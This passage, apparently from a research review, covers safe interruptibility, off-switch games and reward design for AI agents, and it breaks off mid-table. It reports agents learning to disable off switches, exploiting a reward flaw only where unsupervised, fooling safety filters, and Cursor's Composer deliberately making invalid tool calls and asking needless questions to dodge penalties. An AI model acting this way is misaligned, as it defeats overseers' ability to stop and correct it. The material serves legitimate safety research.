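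In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified made it more willing to wait, but it produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

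#### Why a fixed grader removes the gain

An agent trained on outcome reward is scored by a program that doesn't consult the reviewer. If we replace U in the inequality with that score, r, the two sides are equal, because r is either 0 or 1 and so is never lower than the 0 given for being stopped. Even a reviewer who predicted the test results perfectly would not improve the agent's expected score, because failed and refused repairs both score 0. If the reviewer ever refuses a repair that would have passed, asking lowers the expected score.

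A fallback restores some of the gain if the reviewer's judgement predicts the test results. Suppose that only 20% of the database changes the reviewer refuses would have passed. An agent that skips the gate then succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time, while one that asks and falls back still succeeds 86%. But if the reviewer refuses changes because of harm that the tests don't cover, such as deleted customer records, an agent that skips the gate still succeeds 90% of the time.

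### Training agents to ask

Outcome reward gives an agent a better reason to ask when it can't pass the tests without information that only a person can give it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed essential details from 300 software and database tasks. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick" pit stops in a race without defining quick. The agent could get each detail by asking a simulated person a specific question.

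Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the details, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Of the four models tested, all from early 2026 or before, it scored highest when the models had to ask for details. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

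Asking questions did not lower a model's chance of passing these tests, and guessing almost never worked, so asking was the better strategy. The models may have learned to guess during earlier training on tasks with complete instructions. Trinh and colleagues argue that current training does not penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

Researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that uncovered a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of missing details it had uncovered. With four details missing, a useful question therefore added 0.55 in total, so asking raised the expected reward if the question had more than about a 15% chance of being useful.

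The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, although this reward had no term for solving them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

#### A price for each question

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, told the model what each question would cost. They gave it ambiguous questions, such as how many basketball championships a university had won, without saying whether the user meant the men's or women's team. The reward was

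accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. Asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. A question that raises it by 15 points is worth asking at a price of 2 but not at a price of 20.

The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, with several penalties and compared it with larger models that were only given the penalties in their instructions. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model asked a question.

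| Price of a question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price rose, so stating a price doesn't ensure that a model responds sensibly. The trained model adjusted to prices it had not seen in training.

Lucky guesses are another problem for this kind of training, because they avoid the penalty for asking. Berant and colleagues therefore chose training examples of whichever strategy did best on average across all the meanings a question could have.

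In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) based the penalty for a question on how much work it caused. The agent lost 0.1 for a question that the simulated user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require extra work from the user, such as inspecting the code. It gained 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions easily.

When requests were vague, the share of coding tasks on which the agent asked a question rose from 50% to 100%, while the agent still seldom asked about precise requests. Without a penalty for bad questions, those that were unanswerable or took a lot of work to answer became more common throughout training. But Sun and colleagues limited the total reward to between 0 and 1, so an agent that was going to fail the task anyway lost almost nothing by asking bad questions.

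Thirty-three people with programming experience also used the agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and users thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. Some complained that it asked too many questions or that its questions were too generic. Its questions also took more work to answer than the other agents' questions, which suggests the simulated users were an imperfect guide to what real people find tiring.

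Other researchers reward the quality of a question directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question for the information its answer adds, and *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a second language model as a judge. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes rewards becoming more elaborate as simulated users become vaguer, more emotional and more varied.

The simulated people in the experiments by Trinh, Berant and Sun provide information, but they don't grant or refuse permission. An agent could learn from them to ask what a user meant without learning to wait for approval or accept a refusal.

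### Asking to escape a bad score

An agent can also learn to ask too many questions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on how real users respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the model learned to avoid negative rewards.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. Discarding episodes can thus give a model an incentive to get itself stopped. Cursor removed the incentive by scoring invalid calls as negative examples.

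In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. The rate of editing fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. The agent scores higher on average by asking whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept, even when it has nothing to learn from the answer. A penalty of 0.2 per question lowers this threshold to 40%, but the agent can still use questions to avoid its hardest edits. Scoring the edit that eventually follows the question would address the cause, because asking would then only delay the score.

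Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Composer showed either behaviour, and they don't publish the new reward. They describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce the same pattern without any intention, since the calls spared the model a penalty. Their account is still valuable evidence because it comes from a commercial system and both behaviours were serious enough for the company to change its training.

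### Approvals in real use

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

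Claude Code also stopped on its own to consult the user. It did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval or confirmation in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that the model may not be asking at the right moments. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, which is another source of error.

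Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more common than requests for clarification in the public software projects they studied. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, so it remains unclear whether clarification requests or interruptions are more common.

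Frequent approval requests also burden people. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that under the default settings, users can't start a long task and walk away. Auto mode replaces many of these requests with a classifier, a program that checks each action for signs of danger. The software developer Simon Willison argues that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention.

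Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports second-hand that users approve 93% of permission requests. At that rate, the gated repair in the shop example would succeed 84% of the time even without a fallback, which is better than the display fix. The wait for an answer would then deter an agent more than the risk of refusal would.

A high approval rate may mean that most requests are reasonable, or that people approve them without reading. If people don't read the requests, their answers contain no information about whether the action is good, so an agent in the off-switch game has no reason to prefer asking to acting. Using a classifier as the gate avoids delay and fatigue, but an agent trained this way could learn to find harmful actions that the classifier allows.

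## Safe interruptibility: the definition and the theorems

In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its off switch working because it can learn from whether the human uses it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent having something to learn from the human's choice. They asked which learning algorithms let people interrupt an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

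The theorems assume that the reward function is correct, so people interrupt the agent for reasons such as bad weather, not because the reward has missed a harm. If someone stops a coding agent that is passing its tests while deleting customer records, safe interruptibility means the agent won't learn to avoid being stopped, but it also won't learn from the stop that deleting records is wrong.

### The robot that stays indoors

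Orseau and Armstrong's main example is a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because the outdoor work is more important. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets 0 for the trip. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in.

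In the notation used earlier, the continuation value is v = 1, the score for a stop is c = 0 and the chance of a stop is p = 0.5. Nobody penalised the robot for being shut down, and it maximised its reward correctly. The problem is that it learned about the shutdowns as if they were part of the job, like the weight of the boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to value outdoor work at 1, as if nobody would ever shut it down again. While the shutdowns continue, however, a robot that goes outside earns 0.5 per trip when it could have earned 0.6 indoors. The owners of a safely interruptible agent therefore have to be willing to let it give up some reward.

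### Interruptions as changes to the policy

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with an interruption scheme, which has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on what has happened so far. It could be 1 when a person has sent a stop signal by remote control, or when a sensor detects that the robot is about to fall off a cliff.
- The limit, θ, is the highest probability with which an interruption may take effect. It rises towards 1 over time.
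- The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, chooses the robot's actions during an interruption. It might make the robot stand still or back away from the cliff.

If π is the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interrupts it, and h is the history so far, the agent takes action a with probability

INT(π)(a | h) = θ × I(h) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

For example, if I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the robot follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy otherwise.

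This formula changes the agent's choice of action but not the environment. In the original warehouse task, going outside sometimes led to a shutdown, which affected what the robot learned about going outside. Under the new description, the robot goes outside and then stands still, as if it had decided to. Standing still earns 0, but carrying a box earns 1 as before, and nothing in the robot's experience contradicts this. Whether the robot learns this depends on its learning algorithm.

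The terms I and θ describe how likely the robot is to respond once someone has pressed the stop button, so they are part of the robot's program. They do not describe how often people press the button. The designers decide which signals count, and they don't have to let everyone stop the robot.

Policy documents now also use "interruptibility" in another sense. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The document advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. An agent with working controls can still learn to avoid interruptions, as when a robot learns to keep away from people who might press its stop button. The stop button may also be broken on a robot that has no tendency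 to avoid interruptions.

### The definition

A policy is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the agent eventually acts as well as it could if it were never interrupted again.

To state this precisely, suppose an agent has been learning under interruptions and has reached step t with the history hₜ. Now imagine that the interruptions end. Let V(π | hₜ) be the total reward the agent can expect from following its base policy from there, with later rewards discounted, and let V(π* | hₜ) be the same for the best possible policy, π*. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of limits θₜ rising to 1 gives

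V(π* | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0, so the agent may still act badly now and then, provided that this becomes rare.

Both policies start from the interrupted agent's actual history. If the robot broke an arm during training, the best policy must work with a broken arm too. Orseau and Armstrong compare the policies this way because some mistakes are permanent, and a learner that has made one could never catch up with an agent that hadn't.

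The definition sets no deadline, so a robot could avoid the rain for a very long time and still satisfy it if the habit eventually disappeared.

An agent that already knows the best policy satisfies the definition. Developers could therefore train an agent without interruptions, freeze what it has learned and then add the stop button. The difficulty arises when people interrupt an agent that is still learning.

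### A counterexample with two states

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that maximising reward with the interruptions included can violate the definition. The agent starts in state 1, where action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2, where a gives 1 again. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

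Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. Always choosing b in state 1 is worth 0.9 times as much, or 1.8.

Now suppose an interruption takes effect half the time in state 2. The first a still gives a reward of 1. The next step gives 1 or 0 with equal probability and is discounted by half, so it adds 0.25 on average. Without further interruptions, the remaining steps would add 0.5, for a total of 1.75. The true value is lower because more interruptions may follow.

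| Choice in state 1 | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | Less than 1.75 |
| Always b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises reward under these interruptions therefore chooses b. It never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it. Its value stays 0.2 below that of the best uninterrupted policy forever, which violates even the weak form of the definition.

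The agent does not disable anything here, and it needs no concept of a person or a button. Its record would contain no interruptions, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of good behaviour, as with the robots trained on interventions.

### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that differ in a single term. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking each action a in each state s. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target that combines the reward r just received with an estimate for the next state, s′.

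Q-learning target: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa target: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose both tables in the two-state example start with the correct values for a world without interruptions. In state 1, a is worth 2, and b is worth 1.9 because the agent can switch to a after taking b once. In state 2, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. The agent takes a in state 1, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take b.

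The Q-learning target for a in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate doesn't change. The forced action affects only the entry for b in state 2, which is accurate because b gives a low reward there. When the action is forced, the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because Sarsa uses the forced action as the agent's next step. If interruptions take effect half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75. The estimate for a in state 1 then falls below the 1.9 for b, and the agent starts to prefer b.

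The usual terms for this difference are off-policy and on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, which includes the interruptions.

Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's variant, changes only how Sarsa calculates the target. The agent still obeys interruptions, but the target uses an a′ drawn from the base policy, even when an interruption forced the agent to take a different action. In the example, the base policy would normally choose a in state 2, so the target is 2 again.

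Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong form, and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't satisfy even the weak form. The positive results require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rewards within fixed bounds. The size of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate, and random exploration must fade over time, but the agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often.

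### Leaving room for exploration

Interruptions can prevent that last condition from being met. If people always stop the robot at the loading dock, it never finds out what would happen if it carried on, and no algorithm can learn the value of an action that the agent never takes. The limit θ therefore has to stay below 1 during learning.

Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that works. On the nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n, and an interruption takes effect with probability at most 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose there are m possible actions, and consider one that neither the interruption policy nor the agent's current best guess would choose. Even if someone presses the button on every visit, the agent tries this action with probability

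(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = c × c′ / (m × n)

The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries the action infinitely often. If both probabilities shrank like 1/n instead, their product would shrink like 1/n², which has a finite sum. With four actions and both constants set to 1, the agent would try the action only about 0.4 times on average, however long it learned.

The schedule makes the stop button unreliable early in training. If c′ is 1, an interruption takes effect at most 90% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 99% on the ten-thousandth. If c′ is 0.1, the limit is 90% on the first visit and 99% on the hundredth, but exploration is ten times slower. A one-in-ten failure rate may be acceptable for routine interruptions but would not be for an emergency stop.

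The schedule is designed for the worst case, in which a person interrupts at every step. Real operators interrupt less often, so the agent has more chances to explore, and θ could probably rise faster in practice.

### A result for an ideal agent

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa apply to small, well-behaved worlds in which the agent can return to any state. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a far more capable learner could also be safely interruptible. AIXI, the ideal agent that Martin and colleagues studied, is a poor candidate because what it learns depends too heavily on its initial beliefs. Without extra exploration, it may never reach the best policy, even if it is never interrupted.

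Orseau and Armstrong used another ideal agent, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had defined in 2011. It goes through a fixed list of possible environments and acts on the first one that fits everything it has observed. It sometimes explores at random, for periods that grow longer over time. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often so that θ could rise faster. With their change, θ can be about 93% after a million steps, compared with about 62% at the original rate of exploration.

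The proof rules out the possibility that the agent settles on a wrong environment because of the interruptions:

1. Each time an observation contradicts the current environment, the agent moves further down its list. It can never pass the true environment, because no observation contradicts that one. After finitely many steps, it therefore settles on one environment for good.
2. Suppose that this environment is wrong in a way that keeps costing the agent reward. Then there is a sequence of actions that would expose the error within a fixed number of steps.
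3. Infinitely many periods of exploration are long enough for this sequence and free of interruptions. In one of them, the agent will perform the sequence by chance.
4. The agent then rejects the environment, which contradicts step 1.

The agent also loses some reward when it explores, but exploration becomes rare enough for the average loss to go to 0. The agent therefore meets the weak form of safe interruptibility in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

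Orseau and Armstrong present this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down because a shutdown lowers its expected reward. Great learning ability does not by itself make an agent resist interruptions. However, the result covers only environments without true randomness, and it allows occasional bad behaviour. The agent also cannot be built, because no computer could carry out its calculations.

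### The off-switch test

Leike and colleagues tested the difference between the two kinds of algorithm in the small warehouse described earlier. The direct route to the goal leads through a narrow corridor, where the agent often has to stop to avoid colliding with other workers. An interruption tile in the corridor represents these stops, and the agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. In their summary of the work, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) write that they always want the agent to risk the interruption and leave the button alone.

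The agents learned from the reward, but Leike and colleagues judged them by a measure that the agents never saw. In this warehouse, that measure equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. An agent that takes the corridor therefore loses nothing for being stopped, while one that presses the button loses a point for every extra step.

Leike and colleagues call this measure an imperfect version of safe interruptibility. It fails if the agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted, and it could introduce a bias if developers used it as the training reward. That bias would probably resemble the one caused by discarding stopped episodes.

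They compared two algorithms that use neural networks. A2C is a policy-gradient method that also learns state values. Rainbow descends from Q-learning but uses a network instead of a table. They trained each algorithm for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds and excluded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was sometimes unstable.

As the theory predicts, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow went straight for the goal. The effect looks like only 4 points in the plots because the detour to the button is short. An agent that disables its off switch may score almost as well as one that doesn't, even on a measure designed to distinguish them.

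Rainbow's result depended on which action the software recorded during an interruption. The agent might choose "left" while the program made it go "up", which kept it on the same tile. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up", the action carried out. If the program had recorded "left", going left from that tile would have seemed to fail half the time. The interruption would have become part of the environment again, and the theoretical result would no longer have applied.

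### What else these algorithms ignore

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result for Q-learning to any case where the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose, including when a supervisor inspects the agent's whole policy before letting it act. If the agent still tries every action in every state often enough, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes this kind of model as the closest formal match to the overrides of uncrewed aircraft it studies.

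Langlois and Everitt also reran the off-switch test with four algorithms, training each for 100 million steps. The four included a version of Sarsa that works like Safe Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. They ran the same algorithms in a smaller version of a second world by Leike and colleagues, where the agent can drink whisky on its way to a gold coin. The whisky gives a small immediate reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

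| Algorithm | Heads for the button that disables the off switch? | Heads for the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with actions from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm fails one of the two tests. An agent that ignores outside changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores how the whisky damages its control over its own moves. If designers can tell the two cases apart in advance, they can avoid this trade-off by recording the executed action for interruptions, so that the agent ignores them, and the chosen action for damage, so that the agent learns to avoid the damage.

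The modified Sarsa was less stable than it appears in the table. Towards the end of training, its average probability of disabling the off switch rose, and individual runs alternated between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably because the update size stayed fixed, whereas the theorems require it to shrink.

In a third experiment, agents had a chance to deceive a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and a random switch reverses its choice 10% of the time. In the simulation, the agent earns 0 points for honest work and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 for the same options. If the agent is in the real task, the supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborts the real task if the policy would exploit the flaw there. The agent loses 3 points if this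 happens.

Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor caught them every time. By the payoffs above, they averaged −2.6 per episode. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, which nobody supervised, and exploited the flaw there for an average of 0.6. The evolution strategy worked honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. It averaged 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that was always honest. Each algorithm ended with the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs.

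Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's policy may be preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward function. Still, the agent did not learn to behave better after millions of aborted attempts. A safely interruptible agent doesn't resist interruption, but it keeps attempting what the supervisor has to prevent.

### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

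An agent can also learn to prevent another agent from being interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but he is now too afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

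Q-learning isn't enough to prevent this if each agent learns only about its own actions. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose action 0 or action 1 and earn a point when their choices match. Suppose the second agent prefers action 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time. The first agent then earns a point 10% of the time when it plays action 0. If interruptions force the second agent to play action 1 in 90% of steps, this falls to 1%. The first agent can't observe the cause, so it learns a lower value for action 0.

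Q-learning works again if every agent observes everyone's actions and learns about them together, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions in every state. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a signal that informs all agents whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they can leave that step out of their learning. They prove that this removes the interruptions' influence on what an agent learns from each remaining step. The proof assumes that interruptions depend on the situation and not on how the step turns out. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting whole interrupted episodes, by contrast, can introduce its own bias.

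## Whether the theorems reach policy-gradient training

Most developers train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, but the theorems about safe interruptibility cover Q-learning, Safe Sarsa and an ideal agent that nobody can build. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and give policy search as an example. One of the two works they cite for policy search is Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm from which GRPO descends.

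A year later, Leike and colleagues were more definite, listing policy gradient alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible. They added that a simple modification can sometimes fix such algorithms, citing Orseau and Armstrong, but the modification in that paper is for Sarsa only.

### The conditions of the proofs

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states that the agent visits again and again. A language-model agent's state includes all the text so far and the files and servers it has changed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 65,536 tokens per attempt, the number of possible texts is finite but so large, about 10^327,680, that the agent will almost never read the same long text twice. A neural network instead generalises from similar texts, which the proofs don't cover. Leike and colleagues' Rainbow agent also used a neural network and still ignored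 interruptions, so a table with an entry for each state isn't always necessary, but that agent's world was a grid of at most 100 cells.

The shrinking updates that the proofs require can also be impractical. Langlois and Everitt kept the update size fixed in their off-switch test because agents with shrinking updates were extremely slow to learn how bad a permanent interruption was.

Exploration is a bigger problem. The agents in the proofs sometimes choose an action at random. A language model explores only through the randomness of its sampling, so an action with a probability of one in a million stays that rare until something reinforces it. GRPO also learns only from differences within a small group of attempts. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on making models reason more efficiently, uses groups of eight. If an agent tries a behaviour in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of such groups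 contain no example of it.

A fixed time limit can also prevent any exploration past that limit. Orseau and Armstrong keep the interruption probability θ below 1 during learning so that the agent sometimes finds out what would have happened next. A timer that ends every attempt at 1,800 seconds has θ = 1. To keep θ below 1, developers would have to let a random share of attempts run past the limit, and none of the pipelines described earlier is reported to do this.

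Finally, the proofs concern algorithms that learn action values. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods are not a primary part of language-model training, largely because there are too many possible outputs to value each one. The lack of action values matters more than the size of the state space, because Q-learning ignores interruptions by using its estimate of the best next action's value instead of what actually happened next, and GRPO has no such estimate.

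#### A test that doesn't require convergence

An algorithm could treat interruptions neutrally without reaching the best policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues dropped the requirement of optimal behaviour because learning among several agents often doesn't converge. Their definition still requires unlimited exploration, and it requires that the distribution of the next update, given the current estimates, the state and the action, doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are.

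Q-learning passes this test, since its update uses only the immediate reward, the next state and its own estimates. GRPO fails it in two ways. The credit for an early step depends on the final score, so a stop at step 40 changes the update for step 3. That credit also depends on whether other attempts were stopped. In the earlier example, the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the timer had cut off the fourth attempt. The first attempt's reward was 0.75 above the group mean. If the fourth attempt had finished and passed, the mean would have been 0.5, and the first attempt's reward would have been only 0.5 above it.

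### When a stop ends the episode

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption replaces the agent's action, and the agent keeps learning from what follows. A timeout ends the episode and fixes its score. Despite this difference, Q-learning could still ignore a timeout if the software recorded it correctly.

Suppose the shop agent has a repair ready. If it submits at once, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it first runs the full test suite and fixes what it finds, the repairs it submits succeed 80% of the time, but the timer ends half of these attempts just before submission.

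The software could record the timeout as a consequence of running the tests. Q-learning then gives running the tests a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the agent learns to skip them. Alternatively, the software could record that the agent finished its tests and then took an action called "halt", which ended the episode with a score of 0. Q-learning then gives "halt" a value of 0 and submission after testing a value of 0.8. It uses the higher of the two as the value of running the tests, so the timer has no effect on that value.

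Langlois and Everitt describe the same choice for the off switch and the whisky. The training libraries described earlier record a timeout as an ending with a label and a score, so even Q-learning would learn to avoid timeouts there.

The choice of record makes no difference to GRPO, because attempts that run the tests average 0.4 and attempts that submit at once average 0.6 under both. Leaving the word "halt" out of the update doesn't help either, because the score of 0 still applies to everything the agent wrote before that word.

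Approval gates fit the theorems' model better than timers do. If a reviewer refuses a database change and the agent carries on, the refusal has in effect replaced the agent's action with doing nothing. But a refusal that ends the attempt has the same problem as a timeout.

Möhn, in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, tested interruptions that end the episode. The agent balanced a pole on a cart and was interrupted whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning both estimated values with a formula instead of a table. Möhn trained each algorithm from scratch at least 156 times, for 200 episodes per run, with and without interruptions.

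The results were inconclusive. The record of where the Q-learning cart spent its time looked stable for six million steps and then began to change again. Möhn had earlier concluded that interruptions noticeably influenced both algorithms, but withdrew that conclusion after finding flaws in the method. He suggests repeating the test with interruptions that replace the agent's actions, as in the theorems. Without that change, the experiment can't refute the result for Q-learning, since an agent that loses future reward when an episode ends has a reason to avoid ending it.

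### Deleting interrupted episodes

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting stopped episodes, a seemingly obvious way to keep stops from distorting what the agent learns, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In support, they cite a worked example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*.

In the example, an agent chooses between actions a and b. Ignoring discounting, b is worth 1/2 on average and a is worth 1/3. Action a can lead to a good state worth 2/3 or to a worse one. Suppose a person always interrupts the agent in the worse state and the trainer deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, a always leads to the good state, so it appears to be worth 2/3. The agent switches to a and is interrupted more often. More data doesn't correct the error, which also persists if the chance of interruption in the worse state is slightly below 1.

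The same bias rewarded the stalling policy under GRPO, where discarding made the avoidance incentive equal to v − g. The agent in this example learns action values instead, so changing the learning algorithm wouldn't by itself make discarding safe.

El Mhamdi and colleagues can safely delete interrupted steps because each step in their setting has its own reward and next state. In training with an outcome reward, a step in the middle of an attempt has no reward until the attempt ends, so there is no obvious way to delete only the interrupted part and still know what the rest was worth.

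Another possible remedy is to give the surviving episodes more weight. If half of the episodes of a certain kind end in a stop, each survivor could count twice. This requires knowing the chance of a stop, and it fails when no episodes survive, as in the worse state of the example. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* mentions a related correction from off-policy learning and says it still has problems.

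### Interruptions on a schedule

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle interruptions the agent can predict, which closely resemble time limits. For example, people might interrupt an agent for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or tell it in advance when an interruption will come. The agent shouldn't resist, but it should prepare so that the interruption does as little harm as possible. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution.

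Safe interruptibility would be the wrong property here, because an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it would start a twelve-minute test suite with ten minutes left. Its developers would prefer it to submit what it has, or at least save its work and leave a note on what remains. The agent has to take the deadline into account when it plans but have no interest in moving it.

Outcome reward teaches only the first of these. Suppose a half-tested repair passes 50% of the time, a fully tested one passes 80%, and a timeout scores 0. Submitting the half-tested repair before the deadline raises the agent's expected reward from 0 to 0.5. Raising the time limit and finishing the tests increases it to 0.8. Pardo and colleagues' agents learned to plan around a visible clock but could not change it, so their results don't show whether an agent would learn to submit before the deadline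 or raise the limit if it could do both.

### What the learning algorithm is trying to satisfy

Langlois and Everitt offer the best available guide to algorithms outside the original theorems. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one element to the usual description of a task:

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any intervention, it equals the policy's probability, π(a | s). If a reviewer approves 80% of database changes, P_A for a database change is 0.8 times the policy's probability, and the rest of that probability goes to doing nothing. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who studies a neural network's internal activity before letting it act.

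An agent can reduce the effect of such interventions in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are weaker, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this tendency an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also shape its policy to avoid triggering the intervention, for example by choosing actions that a filter allows or by appearing harmless to an inspector. This tendency is an adversarial policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

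Whether an algorithm has these incentives depends on its objective, meaning the condition its final policy must satisfy. Langlois and Everitt consider three kinds of objective, the third of which has two versions. A Bellman equation, which appears in the table, defines an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

| Objective | What comes next in the calculation | Algorithm | Steers away from interventions? | Shapes its policy to avoid triggering them? |
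|---|---|---|---|---|
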